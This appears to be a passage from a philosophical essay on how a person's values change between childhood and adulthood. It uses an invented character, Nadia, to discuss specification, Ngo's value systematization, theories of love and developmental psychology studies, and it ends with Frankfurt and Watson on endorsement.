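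The problem gets worse over time. *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001), a Vanderbilt University dissertation, warns that even small changes in circumstances can radically alter which set of goals is the most coherent. Suppose one of Nadia's friends moves to Lisbon. The most coherent set may now focus her loyalty on the friend who stayed, but if that friend has a baby and stops answering the phone, it may shift back. Someone who changed their goals each time this happened would hardly be loyal to anybody. The dissertation concludes that coherence needs some element of stability over time.

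Richardson's definition also contains a tension. Whatever satisfies the narrower end must satisfy the original, which suggests that the original survives intact, but he also says that specification changes a person's norms. Both are true of Nadia's rule about emergencies. Going to an injured friend is a way of standing by her, but once Nadia adopts the rule, she may stop thinking that it is disloyal to miss a birthday. She would then have lost part of what loyalty meant to her without breaking any of the three conditions.

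The best reply to Millgram is to ask less of the test. Nadia doesn't need the best of a million combinations. She needs to know whether the weekly evening is better than the kind messages, given the four or five things she can see are at stake, and a method that works locally may be good enough for that. She can also borrow from Millgram's own theory. If she keeps the evening free for a year and finds that she and her friend mostly sit in silence, she has learned something that no amount of checking for fit would have told her. And people who reject specification may end up doing something similar. Carson Strong prefers to settle moral questions by comparing cases, but *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts* argues that his method closely resembles specification in structure and function, and that applied ethics can't do without one or the other. (A critic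 from another direction, in *Specifying Specification*, thinks that specification looks "astonishingly similar" to the deduction that lawyers use once someone spells it out. That would embarrass Richardson, who offers it as an alternative to deduction, more than it would trouble Nadia.)

This reply is limited, though, because a local comparison can only rank specifications that Nadia has thought of. If including the rabbit never occurred to her, the comparison can't show that she was right to leave it out.

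### When the broad value disappears

A person who specifies a broad value, by pursuing it through something particular, still holds the broad value. Nadia protects this wetland because she cares about nature, and if it dried up for good she would look for another. By contrast, Ngo's *Value systematization* describes value concretization, a move from broad values to specific ones in which the broad value may be lost. Possible human examples include people who start out caring about doing good in general and gradually come to care mainly about a few causes, people who want a successful career and come to care mainly about particular ambitions, and people who value friendship and come to care mainly about particular friends.

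Ngo's reason for expecting this comes from machine learning. An AI that values acquiring resources might be trained further in a setting where money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn it just as much reward, and if money is the simpler concept, the broader value could fade. Something similar could happen to Nadia after ten years at the same wetland. She knows where the snipe nest and which ditch silts up in March. If a developer drains the place and a charity offers her another wetland to look after, she may not want it. In that case she no longer values the wetland as an example of nature. People often feel both the general value and the particular attachment, so Nadia might take on the new site out of principle and still dislike every visit for the first two years.

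So people can also form particular attachments after they acquire general values. Nadia came to love the wetland through an abstract concern, but that love could be as stubborn as her love for the rabbit was.

Ngo also suggests that concretization can complete the simplification that systematization began. If an agent brings all but one of its values under a single simple value, the remaining one becomes disproportionately complex, and dropping it simplifies the whole set considerably. The rabbit may be a leftover of this kind. Draughts, swimming and the den all came under achievement, and Nadia's friendships came under loyalty, but a stuffed animal doesn't fit neatly under either. If so, she stopped caring about it because it complicated her values, without having learned anything bad about it.

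### Do old attachments become reasons for the new value?

Ngo and Thane Ruthenis disagreed, in the comments on Ngo's essay, about what a broad value does to the attachments beneath it. Ruthenis starts from the fact that people think about the world at several levels. There are individual people, then social groups, then countries, and each level has fewer things to keep track of than the one below. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob but has to think about a whole economy needs to know what each state of the economy is likely to mean for them. Ruthenis proposes, in simplified notation, that she translates her values upwards:

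$$u'(\text{high-level state}) = E[u(\text{low-level state}) \mid \text{high-level state}]$$

Here $u$ measures how good things are for Alice and Bob, and $E$ is an average over all the detailed situations compatible with the high-level state, weighted by their probability. If Alice and Bob usually do well when the economy does, she will favour a strong economy. After a while she may store the result as "I like people" to avoid repeating the calculation.

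Ruthenis holds that this stored value should stay instrumental. It exists for the sake of Alice and Bob, and an ideal agent would check from time to time that it still served them. Humans forget to check, so the more they think on a large scale, the more they drift towards caring about people in general for their own sake. He explains concretization in the same way, except that the translation runs from abstract values to concrete ones.

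For example, in a town of 100 people, including Alice and Bob, Policy 1 would give everyone 1 unit of benefit. Policy 2 would give Alice and Bob 5 units each but leave each of the other 98 people 1 unit worse off.

| | Alice and Bob | Other 98 people | Whole town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 2 | 98 | 100 |
| Policy 2 | 10 | −98 | −88 |

Someone whose only final concern is Alice and Bob should choose policy 2, by 10 to 2. Someone who now cares about everyone for their own sake should choose policy 1, by 100 to −88.

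The two people can vote the same way until they see the details. Suppose both hear only the totals for the whole town, and have no reason to think that Alice and Bob will do better or worse than anybody else. Alice and Bob's expected share is 2 per cent of the total, which is 2 under policy 1 and −1.76 under policy 2, so the person who cares only about them also votes for policy 1. When both people see the full table, only she changes her vote. On Ruthenis's account, an agent who hasn't drifted will always switch back like this.

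Nadia would probably be neither of these people, since she can care about everyone and still care more about her friends. If she gives each stranger's benefit a weight of 1 and each friend's a weight of $w$, policy 1 is worth $98 + 2w$ to her and policy 2 is worth $10w - 98$. She prefers policy 2 only if $w$ is above 24.5. If $w$ is 10, which is already a strong preference for her friends, she would vote for policy 1 and still do much more for Alice than for a stranger.

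Ngo agrees that translated goals would remain instrumental in an agent whose picture of the world was already perfect, and accepts that forgetting probably plays some part in humans. But he thinks Ruthenis is wrong to assume that the lower level stays the same, because new concepts change how people see what they already cared about. He gives the example of students who acquire strong political beliefs and then feel differently about friends who disagree. Ruthenis concedes that people are messy, but asks why someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute would change that goal after learning what the rest of the machine does.

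Ngo answers that she might come to care about whichever gear drives the piston, and be happy to see the original swapped for a copy. Ruthenis thinks this would show only that she had misread her own value from the start, because she changed her mind in response to a new hypothetical case rather than a change in the gear. Ngo then imagines a gear that repairs itself by constantly replacing its atoms. "This gear" is now hard to distinguish from another one, but "the gear that drives the piston" is still easy to define. Someone who wants simple values that apply clearly in many situations therefore has a motive to switch from valuing the first to valuing the second.

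By the end they disagreed less than they had seemed to. Ngo accepted that if a value rests on an accurate concept and conflicts with nothing else, nobody has a reason to change it. The remaining question is largely how people change, and the answer probably varies from person to person. An official who began by worrying about her own grandmother and now thinks only in averages may just have forgotten where she started, while Nadia came to see the tree differently when she learned about habitats.

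But the gear that repairs itself is more troubling than Ngo intended. Suppose Nadia's mother has restuffed the rabbit twice and replaced an ear and most of the fabric. "Whatever helps Nadia sleep" is now a clearer idea than "this rabbit". But a night-light could also help Nadia sleep, and at seven she would have been furious at the exchange. A definition can be simpler and more precise because it leaves out what she cared about.

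### Valuing a thing and valuing its value

G. A. Cohen, an Oxford political philosopher, most directly describes what such a definition leaves out. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), he distinguishes valuing a particular valuable thing from valuing the value it has. Someone who cares only about the value should be willing to destroy a good painting whenever this would produce a slightly better one. Cohen thinks most people would resist, and that they are right to, because the painting itself deserves to be kept. He accepts that a large enough improvement can justify the loss.

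He also notices that people value some things because of a personal connection with them. His example is an old eraser he had kept since his first job as a lecturer. It had no special merit, and he didn't want a better one. The rabbit is like the eraser, but the wetland is more like the painting, because people who have never been there can see why it should survive.

Suppose a developer proposes to drain Nadia's wetland and create another one ten miles away, slightly larger and with a few more species. Nadia should agree if she values the amount of thriving nature in the world, but she has a reason to refuse if she values this particular wetland. Both attitudes can be general. One person wants as much nature as possible, and another wants people to protect existing natural places, wherever they are. The second person cares about far more than one tree, but she doesn't treat trees as interchangeable.

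Ngo's account of systematization doesn't settle which of these general values someone will end up with. A child who hated losing one tree could become either kind of adult. The adult who protects existing places has kept more of what the child felt, because the child wanted that particular tree to survive, and a statistic about forests wouldn't have been any consolation.

### Would a child accept a perfect copy?

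All this assumes that small children want the particular thing. A seven-year-old might insist on her own rabbit only because other rabbits smell wrong. Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom tested this assumption in *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008). According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, they showed children a scientific-looking machine that could supposedly copy any object. The machine was a conjurer's cabinet, and an accomplice behind a screen put in a replica. The children then chose between the original and the copy.

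Children were less likely to accept an identical replacement for an attachment object, such as the toy they took to bed every night, than for a favourite toy. The retailer Maqio's *A child's attachment to a favourite toy*, a far from ideal source, reports that four of 22 children with attachment objects refused to let anyone copy them. Of the other 18, five chose the supposed copy and 13 wanted the original back. Almost two-thirds of the children who had brought ordinary toys chose the copy. The University of Bristol puts the refusals at a quarter, rather than the roughly 18 per cent in Maqio's figures. On either figure, most of the children with attachment objects wanted the original, although the group was small.

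In a second study, children often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more than an identical copy, but they showed no such preference with another kind of valuable object. So it mattered to them who had owned the object, and they weren't simply suspicious of copies.

In *Young children's preference for unique owned objects*, Gelman and Davidson (2016) studied 36 three-year-olds and found that even at this age children preferred certain of their own possessions to possible replacements. The preference doesn't extend to everything children own, and studies of ordinary belongings have given mixed results.

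Children may be partly defending their property, but ownership can't be the whole explanation of the copying experiment, because the ordinary toys belonged to them too and they were much readier to exchange those. *Identical but not interchangeable* (2016) reports three experiments on ownership with 312 preschoolers. The children thought it was fine for someone to take his own toy and leave an identical one for a peer, but not to take the peer's toy and leave his own. They also said that a victim could take back her own property from a thief, but not an identical object that belonged to the thief. Children could make these judgments without any affection for the object.

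Hood explains the preference for originals by essentialism, the intuitive belief that an object has some underlying property that makes it the thing it is. A child may think that the machine can copy her rabbit's fur but not its essence. If so, her preference rests partly on a mistake. But she may only be thinking about the rabbit's history, and she would be right that only the original was with her when she had chickenpox. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, Hood, Gjersoe and Bloom pretended to copy a live hamster. Children of five and six thought that the copy had more of the original's physical properties than of its memories, so they already doubted that copying an animal's body reproduces everything about its past. This finding fits either explanation of why children prefer their original toys.

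Hartley, Colbourne and colleagues (2025) found, in *Investigating children's valuation of authentic and inauthentic objects*, that children became more sensitive with age to who had really owned an object and whether the owner had touched it. The owners were famous, so this doesn't show that a child's private attachment to something like a bedtime rabbit will last. But it counts against the idea that growing up means learning to treat similar things as interchangeable.

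### Why friends aren't replaceable

Philosophers of love have a version of the same problem. If Nadia loves her friend for being funny and kind, she ought to be equally happy with someone else who is just as funny and kind, and happier with someone funnier. She also ought to lose interest if her friend becomes depressed and stops making jokes. Hardly anyone thinks love works like this.

J. David Velleman's answer in *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999) draws on Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Anything with a price can be replaced by something else of equal price. A person has dignity, and the right response to it is to appreciate her without comparing her with anyone. So two people can have the same value even though neither can replace the other. But since everyone has this value, it doesn't explain why Nadia should love her friend and not the woman in the next flat. Velleman says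 that we see the value of only a few people clearly enough to love them. That may be true, but then Nadia's twenty years with her friend seem to matter for little more than helping her see her friend's value clearly.

In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny argues that the relationship itself, including its history, justifies love. A perfect duplicate of Nadia's friend would never have sat beside her on the school bus, so Nadia would have no reason to love the duplicate in the same way. People sometimes object that, on this view, Nadia cares about the friendship when she should care about the friend. Kolodny can reply that Nadia still loves her friend, and that the friendship is her reason for doing so.

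Harry Frankfurt doesn't think love needs a justification. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004) he says that a person's children are precious to him because he loves them, and that his love doesn't depend on first noticing their value. A substitute won't do, because loving someone means caring about that individual and not about an example of something. This view makes love hard to criticise, since someone devoted to a person of no merit need not have made a mistake. But the view applies easily to a stuffed rabbit, which has no dignity and can't take part in a relationship.

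Frankfurt's and Kolodny's views also differ on what happens after love ends. If the rabbit mattered only because Nadia loved it, as Frankfurt's view suggests, it stops mattering when she stops loving it. If their history gave her a reason to love it, as Kolodny's view suggests, that history is still real when she is thirty, and she may still have some reason to look after the rabbit even if she no longer feels anything for it. Applying Kolodny's idea to a toy stretches it, since the rabbit contributed very little to the relationship. Whether the wishes she had as a child still count is a separate question.

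### Could loyalty accept a substitute for the rabbit?

A substitute would have satisfied some of Nadia's childhood desires quite well. If her brother had given up draughts for chess, she would probably have been content to beat him at chess. The same is true of the tree only if she would have accepted a sapling in its place, a question raised earlier.

Loyalty is a general value, but being loyal means not exchanging one object of devotion for another. It would therefore be a poor excuse for her to say that she hasn't abandoned the rabbit because the devotion she once gave it now goes to her friends. This treats loyalty as a quantity that she can move between objects, so long as the total doesn't fall. A woman who dropped an old friend for a new one and said she was as loyal as before would have misunderstood the word.

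Her better defence is that people owe loyalty only to those they can let down, and no one can let down a stuffed animal. Then her friends haven't replaced the rabbit, because loyalty never applied to it. This is an attractive way to specify loyalty, but it fits poorly with how people feel about some objects. They feel that it would be shabby to throw out a dead parent's watch, and they don't all mean that it would be unfair to the parent.

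If Nadia shares that feeling, she can stay loyal to the rabbit without sleeping with it or worrying that it is lonely. She can keep it dry, mend it if moths damage it, and not let anyone throw it away. At seven she wanted to keep the rabbit, and she is still keeping it, though as a child she meant much more by that.

An identical rabbit wouldn't satisfy what Nadia wanted at seven, even if nobody could tell the difference, because it wouldn't be her rabbit. Suppose the attic floods and her mother quietly buys another from the same manufacturer, rubs it with sandpaper and puts it in the box. Nadia looks in at Christmas and is pleased to see it. If her mother then confesses, Nadia's reaction will show what she cares about as an adult. She may laugh and close the box, in which case she just liked having a souvenir of her childhood. But if she minds, even slightly, and wants to know what happened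 to the other one, she still cares about that particular rabbit.

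## What do studies of children and adults show?

Nadia is invented, and real children may not change as she did. Psychologists have asked thousands of children what matters to them, then asked them again months or years later. Other researchers have asked people to predict their own future tastes, or to judge whether someone who has changed is now more truly himself. These studies provide only indirect evidence about endorsement, because researchers seldom ask people whether they approve of a change in their own values.

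### How stable are a child's values?

Most of this research uses Shalom Schwartz's theory of personal values, which lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is care for the people close to you, and universalism extends that care to everyone and to nature. Schwartz arranges the ten in a circle, with values that go together easily, such as self-direction and stimulation, next to each other and values that are hard to pursue together, such as self-direction and conformity, on opposite sides.

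Small children can't rate the importance of "achievement", so researchers show them someone acting on a value instead. One questionnaire has 20 captioned pictures, two for each value. Another has 21 short animations, and the child repeatedly picks the one most like her and the one least like her. *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children* used an animated test of this kind with 329 children aged five to twelve, and found that children as young as five chose consistently.

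However, the researchers decide which general value each picture represents. If Nadia picks a picture of a child winning a prize, they record a point for achievement, although she may be thinking only of her brother and the draughts board. These tests can show which kinds of activity a child prefers, but they can't easily show when she begins to care about achievement as such.

Children's priorities become steadier as they grow. Daniel, Misgav and Chomsky (2024), in *Middle childhood development in personal values*, questioned 298 children four times, a year apart, starting at an average age of seven. The older the children were, the less their rank relative to each other on a given value changed. They also tended to change in the same direction, giving more importance to values of growth and less to values of protection. The trend towards stability continues in the teens. Daniel and Benish-Weisman,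 in *Value development during adolescence*, followed 520 Jewish and Arab Israelis from about the age of 14, also with four annual questionnaires, and found that their values became more stable and more coherent.

Values still change a good deal in late adolescence. In *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026) questioned 465 high-school students, three-quarters of them boys, four times between the ages of 15 and 18. They ranked the students on each value and correlated the rankings at the start and three years later. A correlation of 1 would mean that every student kept the same rank, and 0 that the first ranking did not predict the second. The correlations ranged from .30 for freedom of action to .56 for obeying rules. The researchers also compared each student's whole set of priorities with the same student's earlier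 set and found an average correlation of .66. Part of that similarity comes from priorities that nearly all teenagers share, and the correlation for what was distinctive about each student was .45.

Caring for nature became more important to these students relative to their other values, as it did to Nadia. So did having power over other people, while benevolence became less important. Hardly anyone would take the students' growing interest in power as evidence that it matters more than an average 15-year-old thinks. The research described here can show which values people come to hold, and something about how, but not which values are right.

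This instability affects how much weight we can give to prospective endorsement. When we ask whether Nadia at seven would approve of her later values, we assume she has one settled standpoint. If she is like the children in these samples, her verdict at nine might differ from her verdict at seven, and neither is obviously her real opinion. Adults' values change much more slowly, so her approval at thirty will probably last longer. That makes it easier to find out what she thinks, but it doesn't make her a better judge.

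### Does conflict come before change?

According to Ngo, people revise their values partly because unsystematized values leave conflicts unresolved. If he is right, children whose values fit together badly should change them more. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this in *Value incoherence precedes value change*. They pooled 13 samples of children and adolescents from Australia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland, 7,126 in total. Each sample's average age at the start was between 6 and 15, and each participant answered two to six times.

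The researchers placed the ten values on a flat map, with compatible values close together, and placed each child nearest to the values she rated highly. A child who rates both self-direction and conformity at the top fits poorly, because no point on the map is near both. The mismatch between a child's ratings and the map was her incoherence score. Each child got two such scores, one from a map based on her own sample's answers and one from Schwartz's theoretical circle. The researchers also measured how much her values later changed, using the largest change in any single value and how much the ten changes varied.

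Children with less coherent values changed their values more. Of 88 correlations between incoherence and change, 80 were positive and statistically significant. The pooled correlations ranged from .15 to .40, so incoherence accounted for roughly 2 to 16 per cent of the variation in how much children's values changed. Age made little difference to the association.

Some of this association could be noise. If a bored eight-year-old ticks boxes at random, her values will look incoherent, and if she does the same next year, they will seem to have changed too. The association was weaker, at .15 to .29, when the researchers used trends over three or more questionnaires, where one careless set of answers should matter less. It didn't disappear, so noise probably isn't the whole explanation, but we can't tell from this design how much of the association it explains.

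Daniel and colleagues don't claim to know the mechanism. Children may dislike inner conflict, or find that they can't act on two opposed values at once. They may also absorb a more coherent set of values from the people around them. This last possibility seems to fit the finding that incoherence predicted change better when measured against the child's own sample (.29 to .40) than against Schwartz's theory (.15 to .20). Children whose values were unusually arranged for their age and country were especially likely to change them, perhaps because they were working something out or learning to fit in.

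This matters for retrospective endorsement. Nadia may say at thirty that she prefers her present values because they are consistent with one another, whereas the things she wanted at seven conflicted. She could be right and still have acquired her present values by copying her friends.

A child's values can be coherent in this sense without being simple in Ngo's, because the child can give all ten values different weights, in an orderly pattern, without bringing any of them under another. The same word can also mean different things at different ages. In many of the samples, achievement was closer to values such as conformity than to power, and the researchers suggest that schools may teach children to equate doing well with doing as they are told. If Nadia had rated achievement highly at nine and again at thirty, the results would show no change, even if she had meant gold stars the first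 time and bridges the second.

### From "I have brown eyes" to "I am loyal"

Children's descriptions of themselves also become more abstract with age. In *The Development of Self-Conceptions from Childhood to Adolescence*, Raymond Montemayor and Marvin Eisen (1977) asked 262 American pupils aged about ten to eighteen to give twenty answers to the question "Who am I?" Younger pupils mostly wrote about their looks, possessions, address and favourite games. Older pupils wrote more about their beliefs, their motives and how they got on with people.

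This is roughly the difference between Nadia at seven and at thirty, but the study compared pupils of different ages at one time and didn't follow anyone. It also recorded how pupils described themselves, which can differ from what they cared about. A ten-year-old who refuses to tell on a friend may be loyal for years before she thinks to write "loyal" on a form, and a teenager can write it because it sounds good. If the first case is common, some of the apparent move from particular to general values is a change in vocabulary, and adults who say they always had the value but lacked the word are sometimes correct.

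Later work on self-description looked at contradictions. Daniel and colleagues cite research by Susan Harter and others, which found that children and adolescents gradually get better at noticing conflicts within themselves and at tolerating them. This tolerance poses a problem for the view that noticing a conflict drives people to resolve it. A sixteen-year-old who sees that she is generous with her friends and mean to her sister may decide that this is just how she is.

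### Can a small child foresee what she will want?

A child can hardly approve of her later preferences if she can't imagine having different ones. Bélanger, Atance and colleagues (2014) tested this in three experiments with 240 Canadian children aged three to five. They showed the children pairs of items, one appealing to children and one to adults, such as Kool-Aid and coffee, or sticker books and magazines. In the first experiment, every child said which she liked best now. Some then said which they would like best when they were "all grown up", and others said which a grown-up in a photograph liked best. The later experiments added a third group, who said which another child their age would like best as an adult. The researchers counted only the pairs where the child preferred the children's item now.

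The table shows how often, on average, children in the second and third experiments chose the adult item. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Age | Themselves as adults | A grown-up now | Another child as an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36% | 63% | 48% |
| 4 | 50% | 64% | 83% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 94% |

The three-year-olds knew fairly well what adults like, but mostly said that they would go on liking Kool-Aid. Four-year-olds could predict that another child's tastes would change, but did no better than chance when predicting their own. By age five, this difficulty had almost disappeared. The first experiment showed a similar pattern for the two questions it asked.

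The groups were small, with only eight five-year-olds answering each question in the last experiment, and the families in all three experiments were mostly white and middle-class. The answer scored as correct was a stereotype about adults, and the experiments did not follow the children into adulthood to see whether they came to like coffee. Children did better if they had first said what they liked now. *Anchored in the present*, which reports four experiments with 233 participants, found that preschoolers judged their futures more accurately when confronted with their pasts. So a three-year-old's answer may partly reflect how an adult asked the question.

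Older children still doubt that they will change much when they are asked about change in general. *Forever young* (2024) reported two studies of 256 children aged four to eleven, who accepted that they had changed in the past but expected little change in the future. In a third study, with 83 children, this imbalance disappeared when the questions were about other people. Five-year-olds can apparently predict that they will drink coffee while still believing that they will stay much the same overall.

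*The Peter Pan effect*, a 2021 conference abstract, reports four studies of 560 children aged four to seven. The children expected their bodies to change more than their likes and dislikes, but only when they were talking about themselves. The more strongly a child felt about something, the less she expected to change her mind about it. The children overwhelmingly said that people could decide not to change psychologically but could not decide not to grow.

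If children think they have a choice, "I'll never like coffee" may be partly a resolution. At seven, Nadia might say she will always sleep with her rabbit because she can't picture anything else, or because she is promising to. Only the promise would involve approving or disapproving of her later self, since a child can correctly predict a change and still hate it. Nadia is older than the children who failed the coffee task, so when someone tells her about the attic, she probably understands that it could happen to her. That makes her refusal harder to dismiss as a failure of imagination. But her feeling for the rabbit is as strong as any she has, and children seem to be worst at seeing past the present when their feelings are strong.

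### Do adults do any better?

In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years, some predicted how much they would change over the next ten, and some did both. At every age, people thought they had changed a lot but would change relatively little in the future. The researchers called this the end of history illusion because people seemed to think they had finally become who they would always be.

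The illusion also seemed to make them willing to overpay. Smithsonian Magazine's *At What Moment Do You Finally Become Yourself?* reports that one group said they would pay an average of $129 to see their present favourite band in ten years' time, while another said they would pay an average of $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years before.

To test whether people underestimate how much they will change, researchers would ideally record people's predictions and check them ten years later. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objects that Quoidbach and colleagues relied instead on people's memories of their former selves. If 40-year-olds exaggerate how different they were at 30, then 30-year-olds who expect little change may be right. The sample also wasn't typical, since Quoidbach and colleagues recruited the participants in three of the four main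 studies through the website of a French television show. They measured personality with only ten items.

The way predicted change is calculated can also make people seem to underestimate how much they will change. Suppose Rosa rates independence at 4 on a seven-point scale, and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it at 2 or at 6. If she has to answer as her future self would, her best single guess is still 4. The researcher records a predicted change of zero, although Rosa is certain that she will move by two points. Ten years later, she knows which way she moved and reports a change of two. Rosa has made no mistake, but the gap between the two figures looks like an illusion on her part. Asking people directly how much they expect to change would avoid this.

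Some evidence also suggests that people know roughly how personalities develop. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, adults aged 18 to 40 said that they were more open and extraverted than ten years earlier, and didn't expect either trait to change in the next ten. That looks like the illusion, but it also matches a review of earlier research, which found that openness rises until adolescence and then levels off. *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change* considers another explanation, that some people want to believe their present self is the best so far, which leaves little room for improvement.

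The best recent evidence on actual change concerns personality traits, not values. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change between the ages of 15 and 90. The participants rated traits such as extraversion as changing less than nearly everything else on the list. The researchers compared these ratings with data on 166,971 people from eight long-running surveys in four countries. Average changes in the traits were about as large as changes in characteristics such as income, health and self-esteem, and often larger. This supports the idea that people underestimate how much personality changes. But the participants were judging the population as a whole, so the study doesn't show that people are especially likely to underestimate how much they themselves will change.

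For values, the illusion is plausible but not established. If it is real, an adult's prospective verdict has some of the same weakness as a child's. A 25-year-old who says she would never want her mother's life may be judging a change she doesn't seriously expect to undergo. The illusion would also complicate retrospective endorsement. Nadia at thirty looks back on her childhood as if she had finished changing, but at forty she will look back on thirty in the same way. She is judging the rabbit in retrospect, but her view of whatever comes next is still prospective.

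### "That was the real me all along"

Wright and colleagues mention one reason people might believe in stable personalities and still buy self-help books. They may think of improving as uncovering who they were always capable of being, and so not see it as a change in who they are. Nadia does something similar when she says she always cared about nature.

In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested how people decide what belongs to someone's true self, meaning who the person is "deep down". In their first study, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. On this pattern, people would tend to think that a neglectful father who becomes devoted is expressing his true self, while a devoted father who becomes neglectful is being kept from expressing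 his.

The second study showed that participants' own values affected their judgements. Liberals and conservatives tended to disagree about which behaviour showed the true self in the same way that they disagreed about which behaviour was good. A third study tested whether people were simply identifying the true self with feelings rather than considered beliefs. They weren't, since they tended to attribute behaviour they approved of to the true self whether a feeling or a belief had produced it.

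Later experiments suggest that belief in a good true self extends beyond Americans and optimists. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes and Three Interdependent Cultures* (2018), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found it among participants in Russia, Singapore and Colombia, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity.

All these participants were judging other people. In *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels (2017) asked people to imagine changes in themselves. Across five studies, people thought an improvement would disrupt their continuity with their present self less than a change for the worse would. People may judge real changes differently when they look back on them, but these results agree with the judgments about others.

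The experiments suggest that people often decide whether a change revealed someone's true self by whether they like the result. They don't show that anyone has a true self, let alone a good one. The tendency to judge this way weakens a natural defence of retrospective endorsement. Nadia might say that her approval should count because her present values express who she really was as a child. But if she believes that because she approves of those values, it can't also be an independent reason for approving of them. If she had become a property developer who thought wetlands were a waste of good land, she might have remembered herself as a practical child.

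Judgments made before a change can be distorted in the same way. At seven, Nadia thinks that leaving the rabbit in an attic would be terrible, so she is likely to say that a person who did it wouldn't really be her. At thirty, she may say that she has become more herself. We learn little from either remark about what Nadia was like as a girl. Her mother might know more, if she remembers whether Nadia was upset when the farmer dug up the hedge.

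## What is it to endorse a value on reflection?

Nadia's mother may remember whether Nadia minded about the hedge, but she can't approve of a value on Nadia's behalf. Philosophers disagree about what Nadia would be doing if she approved of one herself. Many of their examples involve people who want something and wish they didn't. Suppose Nadia's childhood wish to win never quite left her. At thirty, she and her colleague Tom each enter a footbridge design in a competition. She wants her bridge to be good, but she also wants to beat Tom, much as she once wanted to beat her brother. On some evenings, she stays at her desk only because she wants to beat Tom.

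### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Most other accounts of endorsement respond to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which separates first-order desires, such as wanting a drink, from second-order desires, such as wanting to want a drink or wanting not to. A second-order desire doesn't always amount to approval. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug to understand his patients better, and still be determined never to take it. Approval requires what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition, which means wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

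Frankfurt imagines three addicts with the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict hates the craving and fights it, but always loses. He also wants to stay off the drug, and he wants that desire to be the one he acts on, so he can sensibly say that a force other than his own makes him take it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. The third addict may feel torn, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt calls this addict a wanton. A wanton can be clever about getting the drug, but he never asks whether he wants the craving to determine what he does.

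Nadia resembles the unwilling addict if her rivalry with Tom embarrasses her and she wishes she stayed late only because she cared about the quality of the bridge. She resembles the willing addict if she enjoys the rivalry and would look for a new rival if Tom left the firm. If she stays late without thinking about her motives, she is a wanton in this respect, even if she plans her evenings shrewdly.

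Frankfurt doesn't require people to form their second-order volitions carefully, or on moral grounds. In his later lectures, *Taking Ourselves Seriously* (2005), he requires even less. People identify with a desire when they willingly accept it as their own, which they can do "in weary resignation" and mostly do without noticing. So Nadia could identify with her rivalry by shrugging and thinking that this is what she's like.

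Frankfurt thinks that a desire we reject gives us no reason to act on it. He imagines feeling a desire, out of nowhere, to kill his beloved son. He thinks this desire gives him no reason at all to do it, because he doesn't accept the desire. Some philosophers would say instead that it gives him a weak reason, which much stronger reasons outweigh. On Frankfurt's view, if Nadia rejects her rivalry in this way, the fact that a taller arch would annoy Tom isn't even a small point in the arch's favour.

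A person can accept a desire without caring about its object. She may want to flick away a crumb, for example, and not mind if the wish disappears. Frankfurt says that when she cares about something, she also wants to keep wanting it, and will try to refresh the desire if it starts to fade. Suppose Nadia could take a pill that removed one of her concerns. She might be glad to lose the wish to beat Tom, but she would probably refuse to lose her interest in bridges, even if she knew she wouldn't miss it afterwards.

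### Why should a second desire settle anything?

If Nadia wants to beat Tom and also wants not to be driven by that wish, Frankfurt takes the second desire to express what she really wants. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why it should, since a second-order volition is just another desire. Perhaps Nadia's unease about competing is left over from a school that discouraged showing off. She might be as indifferent to this unease as the wanton is to his craving. A third-order desire could support the second-order one, but it would need the support of a fourth, and so on without end. Stopping at any particular level looks arbitrary.

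Frankfurt had anticipated the regress. He replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Someone who wholeheartedly wants to be moved by the desire to concentrate on his work doesn't need to consider whether he wants to want this, because he has already decided that there is nothing further to ask. Watson finds this reply either lame or self-defeating. If commitment is what gives a desire its authority, then the number of levels doesn't matter. People can also commit themselves directly to doing something. Nadia, for example, can decide to build the best bridge she can without first inspecting her desires and choosing between them.

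Frankfurt later tried another way to stop the regress. In *The Faintest Passion* (1992), he explained identification as satisfaction, which means having no impulse to change one's state of mind. Lacking an impulse isn't a further desire, so nothing else has to approve of it. But someone can be satisfied in this sense because she is too tired or depressed to want anything to change. Peeters, in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, accepts that identification and satisfaction both end the regress, but argues that identification requires too much of a person and satisfaction too little. Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, thinks Frankfurt goes wrong by making identification depend on the person's attitudes to her own desires.

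If satisfaction were enough for endorsement, retrospective endorsement would be easy to achieve. Nadia at thirty has no urge to feel differently about the rabbit, but neither does a man who can't remember whether he ever had one, so he would meet the standard too.

### Judging something worthwhile

Watson's account starts from Plato's idea that thinking something good can motivate us independently of appetite. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming baby in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees anything good in doing this, so they desire it without valuing it.

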